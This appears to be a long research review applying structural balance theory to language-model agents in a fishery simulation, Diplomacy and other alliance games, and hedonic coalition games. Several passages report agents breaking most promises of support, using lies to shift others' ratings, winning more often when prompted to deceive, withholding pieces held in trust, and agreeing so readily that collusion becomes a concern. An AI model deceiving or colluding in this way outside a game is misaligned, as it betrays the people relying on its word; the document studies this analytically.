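The fishery comes from GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Each month, the agents privately choose how many fish to catch, learn what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100. A run lasts 12 months unless the stock falls below 5, which counts as a collapse.

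The group can therefore catch half the stock every month without shrinking it. If the stock starts at 100 fish, three agents who together catch 50 a month would catch 600 in a year. If each took 20 a month instead, the stock would fall to 80 in the second month and 40 in the third, when they would catch the last of the fish, for a total of 160. In the original experiments, all but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best survived the full year in fewer than 54% of runs.

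Shen and colleagues used groups of three and five agents, with every agent in a group running on the same model. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, all of them well behind the best models of late 2026. Each tie was mutual, had a value of 1 or −1, and described one of three kinds of relation:

- **Attitude:** how favourably the agents regard each other
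- **Trust:** how far they believe each other's statements
- **Influence:** whether they follow each other's proposals or go against them

Every agent saw the whole network, including the ties between other agents. In one sample prompt, John and Kate have the most positive attitude toward each other, and both have mutual hostility with Jack.

With three agents, there are eight ways to assign the signs. Shen and colleagues ran each one five times for every model and kind of relation, for a total of 480 runs. They scored the results with a weighted average of five measures. Survival time, the share of runs that lasted the full year, and the avoidance of overfishing each count for a quarter, while total catch and equality each count for an eighth.

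### All friends against all enemies

The table shows how many more points all-friendly groups of three scored than all-hostile ones, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The maximum score is 100.

| Model | Attitude | Trust | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81.4 (80.8 to 82.2) | 80.7 (79.5 to 82.1) | 82.2 (81.6 to 82.8) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68.4 (43.2 to 81.5) | 39.0 (10.1 to 67.7) | 78.1 (76.7 to 81.1) |
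| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.8 (7.7 to 65.7) | 36.5 (7.8 to 65.4) | 38.1 (8.8 to 67.1) |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.7 (−13.7 to 63.4) | 50.2 (21.8 to 78.4) | −21.1 (−52.3 to 15.8) |

Ten of the 12 intervals lie entirely above zero. GPT-4.1's results depended almost entirely on the signs in the prompt, since a gap of 81 points means the friendly groups scored at least 81 and the hostile ones at most 19. Qwen is the exception. Under influence, its friendly groups scored lower on average than its hostile ones, but the interval is too wide to tell the direction of the difference.

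Shen and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the five runs at each extreme. This method can understate the uncertainty in such a small sample. If all five runs at each extreme had ended with the same score, the interval would have had zero width, even though a sixth run might have produced a different score.

Friendly relations raised scores much less reliably when compared with a prompt that did not mention relations. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 stayed close to its usual score, Llama often gained substantially, and the other two models gained in some configurations and lost in others. In 11 of 12 comparisons, groups of three agents scored lower when told that they were all neutral towards one another than when told nothing about their relations. Mentioning relations at all may therefore account for some of the drop in hostile groups' scores.

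### Balance or friendliness

Research on people gives mixed evidence on whether balanced groups perform better. Vaccario and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrissette and colleagues in which balanced groups of three solved problems better than unbalanced ones. But Vaccario and colleagues also report that Wikipedia articles had lower quality when the ties among their editors were more balanced, apparently because editors in opposing camps judged contributions by who wrote them.

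Balance is hard to separate from having friends in workplace data. Askarisichani, Lane and colleagues (2019), in *Structural balance emerges and explains performance in risky decision-making*, inferred the ties among 66 day traders at one firm from their instant messages. Traders were more likely to beat their own average monthly profit when more of their triads were balanced. The researchers counted a triad as balanced if all three traders were friends, or if two were friends and neither had a friendly tie to the third. They counted triads without any friendly tie as unbalanced, and these were by far the most common kind. A trader could therefore score poorly on balance simply for having no friends. The researchers controlled for each trader's number of contacts, which reduces this problem, but they could not assign friendships at random.

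Shen and colleagues assigned friendly and hostile relations to agents in groups of three. They did not analyse their results in terms of structural balance, but the results can be used to test it. A group with one friendly tie is balanced, and a group with two is not. If balance makes groups stable, those with one friendly tie should do better, but if friendliness makes them stable, those with two should.

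Comparing the all-friendly and all-hostile groups cannot settle this, because the all-friendly group is both friendlier and more balanced. The comparison is still evidence against clustering balance as the main cause of success, because three mutual enemies satisfy that weaker condition as well as three friends do, yet usually did much worse.

The groups in the middle are more informative. For GPT-4.1 under attitude, where the extremes differ by 81 points, three simple explanations predict the following scores, measured in points above the all-hostile group:

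| Friendly ties | Pattern | Only balance matters | Each friendly tie helps equally | One hostile tie ruins the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | three enemies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | two friends with a common enemy | 81 | 27 | 0 |
| 2 | one agent whose two friends are enemies | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| 3 | three friends | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The last explanation is plausible in a fishery, because a single greedy agent can cancel out the other two agents' restraint. Balance and friendliness might also both matter. If their effects added up, and groups with one and two friendly ties scored the same, balance would account for about 20 of the 81 points and friendliness for the other 61. Both of those groups would then score about 41 points above the all-hostile group.

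Shen and colleagues report that scores generally rose with the share of friendly ties, but in several sweeps, some friendlier groups at intermediate levels did worse. These reversals are evidence for balance only if they come between one friendly tie and two. A drop from none to one, or from two to three, would contradict both balance and the idea that friendlier groups do better. The reversals are not enough to support balance, as chance could also explain some of them, and Shen and colleagues calculated intervals only for the extremes.

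There are enough runs for a rough test, with 15 at each middle level because any of the three ties can be the one that differs from the other two. For Llama under attitude, the gap between the extremes is 37 points, give or take 29. If runs varied as much at the middle levels, the gap between them would be uncertain by about 17 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a 37-point advantage for the balanced group from the 12-point disadvantage that friendliness alone would predict, but not to detect a 12-point gap reliably.

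### Groups in which every arrangement is balanced

The groups of five provide clearer evidence that friendliness matters. Their prompts described only four ties, arranged as a chain, a star or a branching tree. None of these shapes contains a triad or any other closed loop, so every assignment of signs is balanced under Cartwright and Harary's general definition. Even a star in which the central agent is everyone's enemy is balanced, because the central agent forms one side and the other four agents form the other.

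All-friendly groups still typically scored higher than all-hostile ones. Balance cannot explain the difference, because both were perfectly balanced. However, Shen and colleagues give no intervals for these groups, and the agents may have guessed the ties the prompt left out.

Friendliness does not fully explain the scores either. When Llama agents had only positive influence ties, they outscored agents with no stated relations by 41.0 points in a chain, 27.2 in a star and 0.3 in a tree. Each network has four friendly ties and is perfectly balanced, so the gains evidently also depended on which agents the ties connected or how the prompt described them.

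Alliances can also have little effect in the fishery. An agent that overfishes to hurt an enemy hurts its friends just as much, because everyone depends on the same stock. Two allies could use the monthly discussion to press the third agent to catch less, but this would barely change the score, because equality counts for only an eighth of the total. Even the most unequal division of the catch would lower a surviving group's score by at most 12.5 points.

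The individual catches would be a sharper test than the group scores. In the first month, agents choose their catch before anyone has spoken, so agent A can respond only to the prompt. Each combination of A's ties appears twice among the eight arrangements, once with B and C as friends and once with them as enemies. If hostility in general encourages overfishing, A should always catch more when B and C are enemies. If imbalance does, hostility between B and C should raise A's catch when A likes both or dislikes both, and lower it when A likes one and dislikes the other.

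### Agreement in debates

Shen and colleagues also tested stated relations in debates among three agents running on different models. One team used small OpenAI models, and the other used open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral AI. The agents answered each question independently, then saw one another's answers and revised their own twice. Shen and colleagues counted how often agents that disagreed at first ended up unanimous.

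On opinion questions, which have no correct answer, all-friendly teams reached agreement more often than all-hostile teams in all six comparisons. On two sets of difficult exam questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the open-weight team also agreed more often when its relations were friendly, for every kind of relation the prompt described. The OpenAI team did so in only one of six comparisons.

More agreement did not reliably mean better answers. The clearest case is the open-weight team with influence ties on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions:

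| Outcome when the agents first disagreed | All hostile | All friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and correct | 22.6% | 44.9% |
| Unanimous and wrong | 11.2% | 32.0% |
| Not unanimous | 66.2% | 23.1% |

Friendly relations roughly doubled the rate of correct agreement and nearly tripled the rate of wrong agreement, so the share of unanimous answers that were correct fell from 66.9% to 58.4%. The friendly team abandoned a correct majority in only 1.9% of the cases that had one, compared with 2.8% for the hostile team, a difference well within chance. The additional wrong agreements must therefore have come mainly from debates in which most agents were already wrong or all three disagreed. In those debates, friendliness removed dissent that could have signaled that the answer was uncertain.

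A team's final answer was the one most of its agents gave. The open-weight team's answers were more accurate with friendly relations than with hostile ones in all six comparisons. But across both teams, stating friendly relations gave lower accuracy than leaving relations out in 10 of 12 comparisons, the same in one and higher in one. Agents that agree too readily also raise a concern about collusion.

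Unanimity is a poor measure of whether a team has formed camps. If two friends agree and their common enemy holds out, the team has split as structural balance predicts, but a unanimity measure counts this only as a failure to agree. To look for camps, a researcher could check whether the two agents that agreed in a split team were usually the friends.

The effect on agreement was less sensitive to wording than Cisneros-Velarde's balance scores. On 100 of the MMLU-Pro questions, friendly influence ties raised the open-weight team's rate of agreement by 32 percentage points with the original prompt, 40 with a paraphrase and 43 with the ties listed in a different order. Shen and colleagues tested these prompt changes only on all-friendly and all-hostile teams, so the test does not show whether the results for mixed groups are equally robust.

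### Relations the agents must act on

The fishery prompt ends its description of the ties with the instruction "You make all your decisions considering the attitudes among all of you". It defines the lowest attitude score as "hostility and resentment". An agent that overfishes may just be playing the role the prompt gave it. Its behaviour shows that stated relations can change what a group does, but agents might respond differently to hostility that developed through their own interactions.

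Two changes to the prompt would show how much the agents' behavior depends on the instruction. The first would describe the same relations without telling the agents to consider them. The second would describe friendships and feuds among fishermen who do not use this fishery. If the group still overfished after reading about strangers' feuds, hostile language alone would be enough to cause a collapse.

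## Alliances and betrayal in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players control the great powers of Europe just before the First World War. The board has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins alone. Each turn, the players negotiate, mostly in private and in pairs, then submit their orders simultaneously. Battles are decided without dice. The side with more units wins, and ties go to the defender. A unit can support another player's unit instead of moving, so players often need an ally's help to take a province. But promises are not binding, and every ally is also a rival for the 18 centres, unless the survivors settle for a draw.

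Diplomacy players make and break their own ties, whereas a prompt fixed the ties between agents in the fishery. The players' orders show who helped or attacked whom. No published study appears to have counted balanced triads in Diplomacy or any other game between language models. The evidence so far covers how often models keep promises, how they rate other players and whom they attack.

### Balance and the pursuit of advantage

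A player that cares only about winning will often act as structural balance predicts. If France and Germany are both fighting England, each benefits when the other ties down English units. They have a reason to cooperate even if their shared enmity does nothing to make them friendly. The two explanations differ more clearly in other situations:

| Situation | Balance predicts | Pursuit of advantage predicts |
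|---|---|---|
| A and B have a common enemy, C | A and B become allies | The same, while C is worth fighting |
| A's friends B and C go to war | A takes a side or reconciles them | A may stay friends with both while they weaken each other |
| A's ally B takes the lead | A stays loyal and opposes B's enemies | A joins B's enemies against B |
| A and B have nearly eliminated C | The alliance lasts | The alliance ends when either can gain more by attacking the other |

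The second situation is especially useful because people reliably avoid having two friends who are enemies, but a Diplomacy player might welcome it.

An alliance against the leader is harder to interpret. If six powers unite against the seventh, every triad is balanced, so counting balanced triads afterwards would support balance theory even if the six united out of fear of losing. The behavior of the leader's former allies while the alliance was forming is more informative.

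### Turning orders into signs

*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar et al., 2015) used players' orders to identify friends and enemies in 249 online games between people. It treated support as friendly and invasion as hostile, and ignored ambiguous moves, such as two players trying to enter the same empty province, because allies sometimes do this to keep the province empty.

In these games, a friendship was about five times as likely to turn hostile as a hostile pair was to become friends. Two-season friendships ended 35% of the time, while two-season conflicts were resolved only 7% of the time. If language models play similarly, triads of mutual enemies could become more common during a game, lowering the share of balanced triads.

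The following invented example converts three years of orders into signs:

| Year | Orders | France–Germany | France–England | England–Germany | Triad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Germany supports a French attack on English-held Belgium. England attacks a German fleet in Holland. | + | − | − | balanced |
| 1904 | France betrays Germany by attacking Munich. France attacks an English fleet in the Channel, and England attacks Holland again. | − | − | − | unbalanced |
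| 1905 | England supports a German attack on Belgium, now held by France. France attacks the Channel again. | − | − | + | balanced |

France's betrayal left England, France and Germany as mutual enemies. Structural balance predicts that two of them will ally, but not which two. If France had become the strongest power, the pursuit of advantage would also predict that England and Germany would ally. If Germany had been close to collapse, England might instead have helped France finish it off, which would also have balanced the triad. Under clustering balance, three mutual enemies are already balanced, so the three powers had no need to change their relations in 1904.

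Niculae and colleagues also counted supporting a player's enemy as a hostile act toward that player. This makes sense in a study of betrayal, but it would build balance into a count of triads. In 1903, Germany's support for the French attack would make Germany hostile to England even if the two had never fought. Every time one power supported another's attack on a third, the three would form a balanced triad, with one friendly tie and two hostile ones. A fair test should therefore mark a pair as friendly or hostile only when one directly supports or attacks the other.

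### How the map produces balance

Geography can also create balanced triads. Austria lies between Italy and Russia, which can both gain by attacking it but cannot easily reach each other. If they cooperate against Austria, the triad is balanced, but their positions on the map are enough to explain the pattern. Other powers, such as England and Turkey, start too far apart to interact much, so many of the 35 possible triads will lack at least one tie.

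Every game begins from the same position, so the same alliances may recur whatever the players think of one another. Randomly shuffling the signs of ties would ignore this and could make the map's influence look like structural balance.

A better null model would take the sign of each pair's tie from the same year of another game, chosen at random. The France–Germany tie might come from one game and the England–Germany tie from another. This preserves how often each pair fights while breaking any connection between ties within a game. The chosen games should also have a similar distribution of supply centres, because an unusually strong Austria could turn several neighbours against it at once.

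### Promises that models broke

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets language models play the full game without special training. They benchmarked 13 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI. Games ended by game year 1925 and had three rounds of negotiation before each set of orders.

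For four models, Duffy and colleagues tracked promises in eight games each. One GPT-4o judge identified France's promises and sorted them into four kinds, and a second compared them with France's next orders. The table shows the percentage of promises broken:

| Promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 34.1 | 18.9 | 49.3 | 28.7 |
| Neutrality | 25.3 | 10.4 | 29.9 | 23.2 |
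| Attack | 62.3 | 59.8 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Support | 74.4 | 65.8 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

"Defence" here mainly means agreeing not to attack, "attack" means joining an attack on someone else, and "support" means backing another player's units. Each of the four models broke 60–78% of its promises to attack or support. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models honour promises that are easy to keep and break those that would most limit their freedom.

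Incompetence could produce much of the same pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires a specific, valid order. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, 6–14% of the models' orders were invalid, and many of the smaller models told their units to stay put more than half the time. Some of the apparent betrayals may have been forgotten promises or mistakes.

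A broken promise of support should not automatically count as a hostile tie. If France promises to support Germany and then does nothing, the orders show no tie. If France attacks Germany instead, the tie is negative. The betrayal rates combine these two cases.

The judging was also uncertain. On 50 messages, three runs of GPT-4o agreed 84% of the time, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.5). The runs differed only in temperature, so their agreement measures GPT-4o's consistency rather than its accuracy.

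Duffy and colleagues report, without giving figures, that models betrayed their immediate neighbours more often. This is consistent with models pursuing advantage, since neighbours have territory worth taking. It also reflects opportunity, because France, for example, cannot invade a distant power early in the game.

### How models treat the leader

After each round of negotiation, the agents in *Democratizing Diplomacy* rated every other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. As an agent gained supply centres, it increasingly rated everyone else as an enemy. The other agents usually lowered their ratings of it too, but those ratings stayed closer to neutral.

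o3 often built a large army while staying on good terms with the other players. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these friendships made it reluctant to take its allies' territory. When they removed negotiation, o3's lead over Kimi K2 grew from 0.65 points, well within chance, to 3.1. This is suggestive, but they did not test whether the change in the lead was itself larger than chance would produce.

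They also staged a position in which the other six powers had allied against Turkey. This position is perfectly balanced, with one camp of six and another of one. If a single power befriended Turkey and kept its other friends, five triads would become unbalanced. Balance theory therefore predicts that the power will turn against Turkey again or fall out with its old allies.

Turkey tried several kinds of persuasion on the other powers, all played by Mistral Small. Lies and apologies changed their ratings more often than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Each trial lasted only one round, which was too short to show whether the changes spread to other ties. Continuing the games and recording all the ratings would directly test structural balance.

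Common enemies also appear in Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a Qwen3 model to play Diplomacy, rewarding it mainly for supply centres, then had other language models summarise the games and suggest how its behaviour had changed. One suggestion was that it focused increasingly on alliances against Germany. When people judged which of two excerpts came from later in training, knowing this suggestion raised their accuracy by 41 percentage points.

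That figure rests on few answers, since the study collected only 277 across 18 suggestions. The finding also fits the pursuit of advantage better than it fits structural balance. The training rewarded territory, and a recurring focus on one power suggests the map mattered more than the ties formed in a particular game.

### Finding alliances in conversations

Alliances that have not yet led to action don't show in players' orders. Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, looked for them in human players' private messages. GPT-4o listed the places two players had discussed. A model from Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing system, then predicted each unit's orders with and without the conversation. A classifier used the difference to judge whether the players had reached an agreement.

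On hand-labelled games, 63% of the agreements the detector found were real, and it found 48% of the real ones. In a larger set of games, it detected 11,008 agreements, and players kept 8,344 (76%) of them. This rate is not directly comparable with the language models' betrayal rates, because vague promises may be harder to detect and easier to break. A network built from these agreements contains only cooperative ties. Adding attacks from the players' orders would make it a signed network.

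Players also need to learn about the relationship between two others before they can respond to it. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, measured eight tactics, including sharing information about a third player's moves. In human games, all eight had weak positive correlations with yearly gains in supply centres, and the correlation for sharing this information was 0.18.

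Li and colleagues then had three small language models write replies at 1,000 points sampled from human games. All three negotiated differently from people, especially in how they offered reassurance and expressed personal thoughts. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 differed most from people in how it discussed moves and shared information about third players. Training on 18,420 human messages from successful turns made all three more humanlike. But the models only wrote replies and did not continue the games, so the study cannot show whether they would have formed different alliances.

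### Other games of alliance and betrayal

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a four-player game based on Risk. Each player has a secret objective to capture two of the board's four regions and can make private, non-binding deals. In 82 games with one human and three language models, people kept 65.4% of their agreements. Models playing from the same starting positions without a human kept 70.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

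Diplomacy rewards flexible alliances. Agents normally won 22.2% of games, compared with 12.3% when they could not negotiate and 32.7% when their prompt encouraged deception. Agents told to stick with one partner won 16.7%, though the drop from 22.2% could be due to chance. If loyalty does reduce an agent's chances, lasting camps would be a poor strategy.

O'Neill and colleagues recorded attacks and negotiations as separate networks, which researchers could combine into one signed network. Models rarely attacked the opponents they negotiated with, so most ties should be clearly positive or negative. Players cannot see attacks that do not involve them, so if B attacks C, A may learn of it only from a message. Researchers could then check whether A treats B differently after the message arrives.

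So Long Sucker, a four-player game that John Nash helped to design, requires players to betray their allies to win. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash offered to keep weaker models' pieces safe in an "alliance bank", then did not return them. In 16 games between four copies of Gemini, the bank never appeared, and the copies often talked about taking turns fairly. Each copy won about a quarter of the games, but this is weak evidence of cooperation, because identical players would win equally often on average even if they constantly betrayed one another. The talk of taking turns is better evidence that all four copies were on friendly terms.

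In another 605 games, one person faced three models and won 88.4% of the time. When a model captured a pile and chose whose piece to remove, it chose another model's 86% of the time. Picking evenly among its three opponents would give 67%, though the available choices depend on whose pieces are in the pile. The models did not unite against the person.

Elimination games, in which models vote one another out as in the television show *Survivor*, also produce useful records. *Elimination Game*, an online viewer for one such contest, shows alliances in green and votes in red, which is close to a signed network. SourcePulse's *elimination_game by lechmazur* lists betrayal of close allies among the contest's measures, but this describes pairs rather than triads. Votes are a flawed measure of hostility because everyone has to vote against someone. Two allies who vote for the same target automatically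 form a balanced triad with it, much as two allies do when they attack the same player in Diplomacy.

### A test using game logs

The Diplomacy software records the agents' ratings of each other and their orders, so researchers could build two signed networks for each season, one from the ratings and one from the orders. In the ratings network, "ally" and "friendly" would count as positive, "enemy" and "unfriendly" as negative, and "neutral" as no tie. The analysis should keep the rating a power gives another separate from the rating it gets back, because the two often differ. GPT-4o, for example, rated other powers lower than they rated it in more than 40% of its relationships.

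Researchers could then compare the balanced share and the frustration index with the null model that mixes ties from different games.

To see whether triads influence later ties, let s_AB be 1 if A is friendly to B, −1 if A is hostile and 0 if there is no tie. A simple model of A's next tie to B is

log-odds(friendly next season) = a_AB + b·s_AB + c·Σ_C s_AC s_BC + d·n_B,

where the model covers only pairs that have a tie next season, n_B is B's number of supply centres and a_AB allows for how friendly A and B usually are in that part of the map. Balance predicts that c will be positive. A tendency to turn against strong players would make d negative. But the pursuit of advantage could also make c positive.

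An experiment could separate the two more clearly. Duffy and colleagues' software can replay a game many times from a chosen point, and 120 replays cost less than $10. Researchers could keep every unit in place and change only the past orders and messages, so that B had supported C in one version and attacked C in the other. They could also vary whether A and C had been friends.

This test would work best on the final turn, when A can no longer gain from future goodwill. A should have a unit that can support B but cannot affect A's own number of supply centres. B's history with C would then give A no reason to choose differently if A cared only about its own result, but an agent following structural balance would be more willing to support B if B had fought A's enemy or helped A's friend.

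## Coalition games with payoffs

A Diplomacy player may attack a neighbour out of enmity or to take valuable territory. In coalition games the rewards are explicit, so researchers can work out which alliances agents would keep if they cared only about those rewards.

In a hedonic game, each agent ranks the coalitions it could belong to. The outcome is a partition, which places every agent in exactly one coalition, possibly alone. Agents care who is in their own coalition, but not how the others group themselves.

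A partition is Nash-stable if no single agent would gain by leaving its coalition to join another or to be alone. Bogomolnaia and Jackson analysed this condition and two others in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (2002). Under individual stability, an agent can join a coalition only if no member there would lose. Core stability requires that no set of agents could all gain by forming their own coalition.

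### When a partition can satisfy everyone

Suppose each agent wants all of its friends in its coalition and none of its enemies. *Boolean Hedonic Games* (2015) uses the term "perfect" for a partition that gives every agent one of its most preferred coalitions. In a complete network with mutual ties, there is a simple test for whether one exists:

*A perfect partition exists if and only if the network has clustering balance, the condition that allows any number of camps.*

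Suppose a perfect partition exists. Two agents in the same coalition must be friends, because neither would accept an enemy. Two agents in different coalitions must be enemies, because otherwise each would be missing a friend. The coalitions are therefore camps, and the network has clustering balance. Conversely, if the network has clustering balance, making each camp a coalition puts every agent with all of its friends and none of its enemies, so the partition is perfect.

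A single triad with exactly one hostile tie rules out a perfect partition. If A likes both B and C, it wants both in its coalition, but B and C refuse to share one. Three mutual enemies can be partitioned perfectly, because each is satisfied alone. An agent that dislikes both B and C gains nothing from their hostility to each other, so these preferences give it no reason to befriend its enemy's enemy.

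The test changes slightly if some pairs of agents are neutral, meaning they don't mind whether they share a coalition. A perfect partition then exists unless a chain of friendships connects two enemies, because everyone along such a chain has to be in the same coalition.

### Stable coalitions without balance

A perfect partition is always Nash-stable, but a Nash-stable partition need not be perfect. Suppose again that A likes B and C, who dislike each other. Each tie is worth 1 or −1, and an agent's payoff is the sum of its ties to the other members of its coalition. Three agents can form five partitions:

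| Partition | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff | Nash-stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A,B}, {C} | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| {A,C}, {B} | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| {A,B,C} | 2 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| {A}, {B,C} | 0 | −1 | −1 | no, all three would gain by moving |
| {A}, {B}, {C} | 0 | 0 | 0 | no, A would gain by joining B or C |

In the partition {A,B}, {C}, agent A would still get 1 if it moved to C. B would get 0 alone and −1 with C. C would get 0 if it joined the other two, because its friendship with A and its enmity with B would cancel out. No agent gains by moving, so the partition is Nash-stable even though the triad is unbalanced.

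When ties are mutual and payoffs add up in this way, a Nash-stable partition always exists. *Cooperative Game Theory Approaches for Network Partitioning* (2017) proves this using the total value of the ties inside coalitions. Whenever an agent raises its payoff by moving, this total rises by the same amount. The number of partitions is finite, so the total cannot rise forever and the moves must stop. A stable partition therefore exists whether or not the network is balanced, and finding one is not evidence of balance.

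A tie is misplaced if it is friendly but links two coalitions, or hostile but lies within one. With ties of 1 and −1, each point an agent gains means one fewer misplaced tie. Vaccario and colleagues describe a related model by Tan and Lü in which agents switch alliances to increase their own fitness. The model quickly reaches a partition with as few misplaced ties as possible. Coalitions can therefore come to fit a signed network well without any agent changing its mind about another.

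The earlier example with ties of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4 shows how this could mislead an observer. In Marvel and colleagues' model, the weak friendship between agents 1 and 3 turned hostile, leaving 1 and 2 united against 3. In a hedonic game with the same ties, {1,2}, {3} is the only Nash-stable partition, because agent 3 would get 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 by joining the other two. The grouping is the same, but agents 1 and 3 are still friends in the hedonic game. An observer who recorded only who joined whom could not tell the two cases apart.

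The same ties can also produce different coalitions, depending on whether agents care more about having friends or avoiding enemies. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (2012) compares these two preferences. If A is friends with both B and C, who are enemies, and all three care more about having friends, only the coalition of all three is Nash-stable, because B and C will tolerate each other to be with A. If they care more about avoiding enemies, B and C separate and A joins one of them.

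One-sided ties can rule out stability. If A likes B but B dislikes A, then A joins B, B leaves, and A follows. *Hedonic Games With Friends, Enemies, and Neutrals* (2022) gives a four-agent example in which one-sided friendship leaves no Nash-stable partition. In the two-agent case, if B could refuse A, they would stay apart, which is individually stable.

Outside constraints can also force enemies to work together. *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games* (2026) considers games that fix the number or sizes of the coalitions. If three mutual enemies have to form two teams, two of them must share one, so being on the same team is poor evidence of friendship under such constraints.

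### Choosing ties instead of partners

In *Signed Network Formation Games and Clustering Balance*, Cisneros-Velarde and Bullo (2019) studied a game in which agents choose their ties rather than their coalitions. Each pair jointly decides whether to be friends or enemies. A pair's payoff is the number of balanced triads it belongs to minus the number of unbalanced ones, ignoring triads in which the third agent is an enemy of both.

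With up to five agents, the Nash equilibria are exactly the networks with clustering balance, but larger groups also have other equilibria. For example, in a group of six, four agents can form a ring in which neighbours are enemies, while all other pairs in the group are friends. Each hostile pair then has two other agents whose ties favour hostility and two whose ties favour friendship, so it gains nothing by changing. In simulations with 10,000 random starts at each size from six to 25 agents, at least 99.7% of the groups reached clustering balance.

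The payoff in this game rewards consistency itself, so the result doesn't show that agents pursuing resources would form camps. Hiller's game, in which agents take resources from weaker enemies, is more relevant to that question. But Cisneros-Velarde and Bullo point out that hostile ties in its equilibria are never mutual, so its camps do not meet their definition of clustering balance.

### Six language models choosing coalitions

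In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had six language model agents play a hedonic game. Two ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024 or earlier. Each agent had scores between 0 and 1 for mathematics, facts and logic. The agents were given a question to answer and repeatedly considered whether to change coalitions, but only one could move per round. A run ended when no agent chose to move. If agents were still moving after 30 rounds, the run counted as unstable.

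The value of a coalition S with |S| members was

v(S) = (average of the members' best scores in the three skills) − 0.15 × |S|^1.3.

The second term is the cost of coordination. Members shared the value equally.

In Guo and colleagues' model of bounded preferences, an agent reliably prefers one coalition to another only if its payoff there is higher by more than ε. If the difference is smaller, it may choose either. They estimated ε at 0.15 for GPT-4, 0.14 for Claude and 0.22 for Llama.

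Their main existence theorem says that a Nash-stable partition exists, and that a computer can find it efficiently, under four assumptions:

- Any two different payoffs available to an agent differ by at least δ.
- Every move that benefits an agent also raises the total value of all the coalitions.
- Adding a more capable agent to a coalition is never worse than adding a less capable one.
- ε is less than δ/2.

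The agents in the experiment did not meet the last assumption. Guo and colleagues put δ at about 0.08, so ε would have to be below 0.04. Their published scores imply a stricter limit, because one GPT-4 agent would get 0.182 by pairing with the other GPT-4 agent and 0.185 by pairing with one of the Claude agents.

A second theorem therefore gives a minimum probability of stability, assuming that the agents' decisions are independent. It depends mainly on how consistently agents answer when asked to compare the same two coalitions again. With five close comparisons answered consistently 86% of the time and ten easy ones answered consistently 98% of the time, the minimum is

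0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35.

The factor of 0.90 is the share of consistent runs that reached stability in the experiment. Using the theorem's minimum of about 0.38 instead would lower the result to about 14%.

Guo and colleagues ran 400 episodes with each of six methods. Chain-of-thought prompts instruct a model to reason step by step before answering. Their own method, Coalition-of-Thought, instructs the model to compare the members' skills, look for complementary strengths, estimate performance, consider coordination costs and then state a preference.

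| Method | Stable runs | Consistency of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random coalitions | 28.3% | not reported |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 0.64 |
| Greedy choice of the highest immediate payoff | 52.1% | 0.71 |
| Chain-of-thought | 58.4% | 0.74 |
| Majority vote over several chains of thought | 62.7% | 0.79 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 |

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) repeats the rates of 73.2% and 58.4% but attributes them to games with four, eight and 16 agents. The original experiment used six. In its separate tests of group size, Coalition-of-Thought's rate fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten, and no test used 16.

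### What "stable" means in this experiment

The gap of 14.8 percentage points between the two prompting methods is too large to attribute to chance. But Guo and colleagues tested stability by asking the agents whether they would prefer another coalition, rather than checking whether they would earn more there. An agent that always answered "stay" would make every partition look stable. Across the five methods with consistency scores, the stability rate rose almost exactly in line with consistency.

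The stable partitions are very different under the payoff formula. Of the 203 ways to partition six agents, only the one with everybody alone is Nash-stable. Even the least capable agent would get 0.51 alone, while no agent could get more than 0.20 in a pair, and members of larger coalitions would get less. Every agent should therefore prefer to be alone, by a margin larger than any of the estimated values of ε.

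The agents usually joined others instead of staying alone. With Coalition-of-Thought, they formed 2.8 coalitions on average, so at most 36% of runs could have ended with all six agents alone. Yet 73.2% of runs counted as stable. The models may have misjudged the cost of coordination or given too much weight to complementary skills, which the prompt told them to consider. They may also have generally preferred working together, which would resemble the friendliness of Llama 3 70B in Cisneros-Velarde's experiment.

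None of this shows that the agents formed alliances based on friendship and enmity. Two agents with the same strengths might stay apart because neither adds anything to the other's coalition. Agents in different coalitions could not harm one another and had no reason to want to.

Converting the coalitions into a signed network would not help. If agents in the same coalition count as friends and all others as enemies, every possible partition has perfect clustering balance. Each agent belongs to only one coalition, so A cannot share a coalition with both B and C unless B and C also share it. In Diplomacy, where promises are not binding, A can make separate deals with both. Structural balance in the converted network would depend only on whether the agents formed more than two coalitions, which in this experiment could reflect skills and coordination costs rather than hostility.

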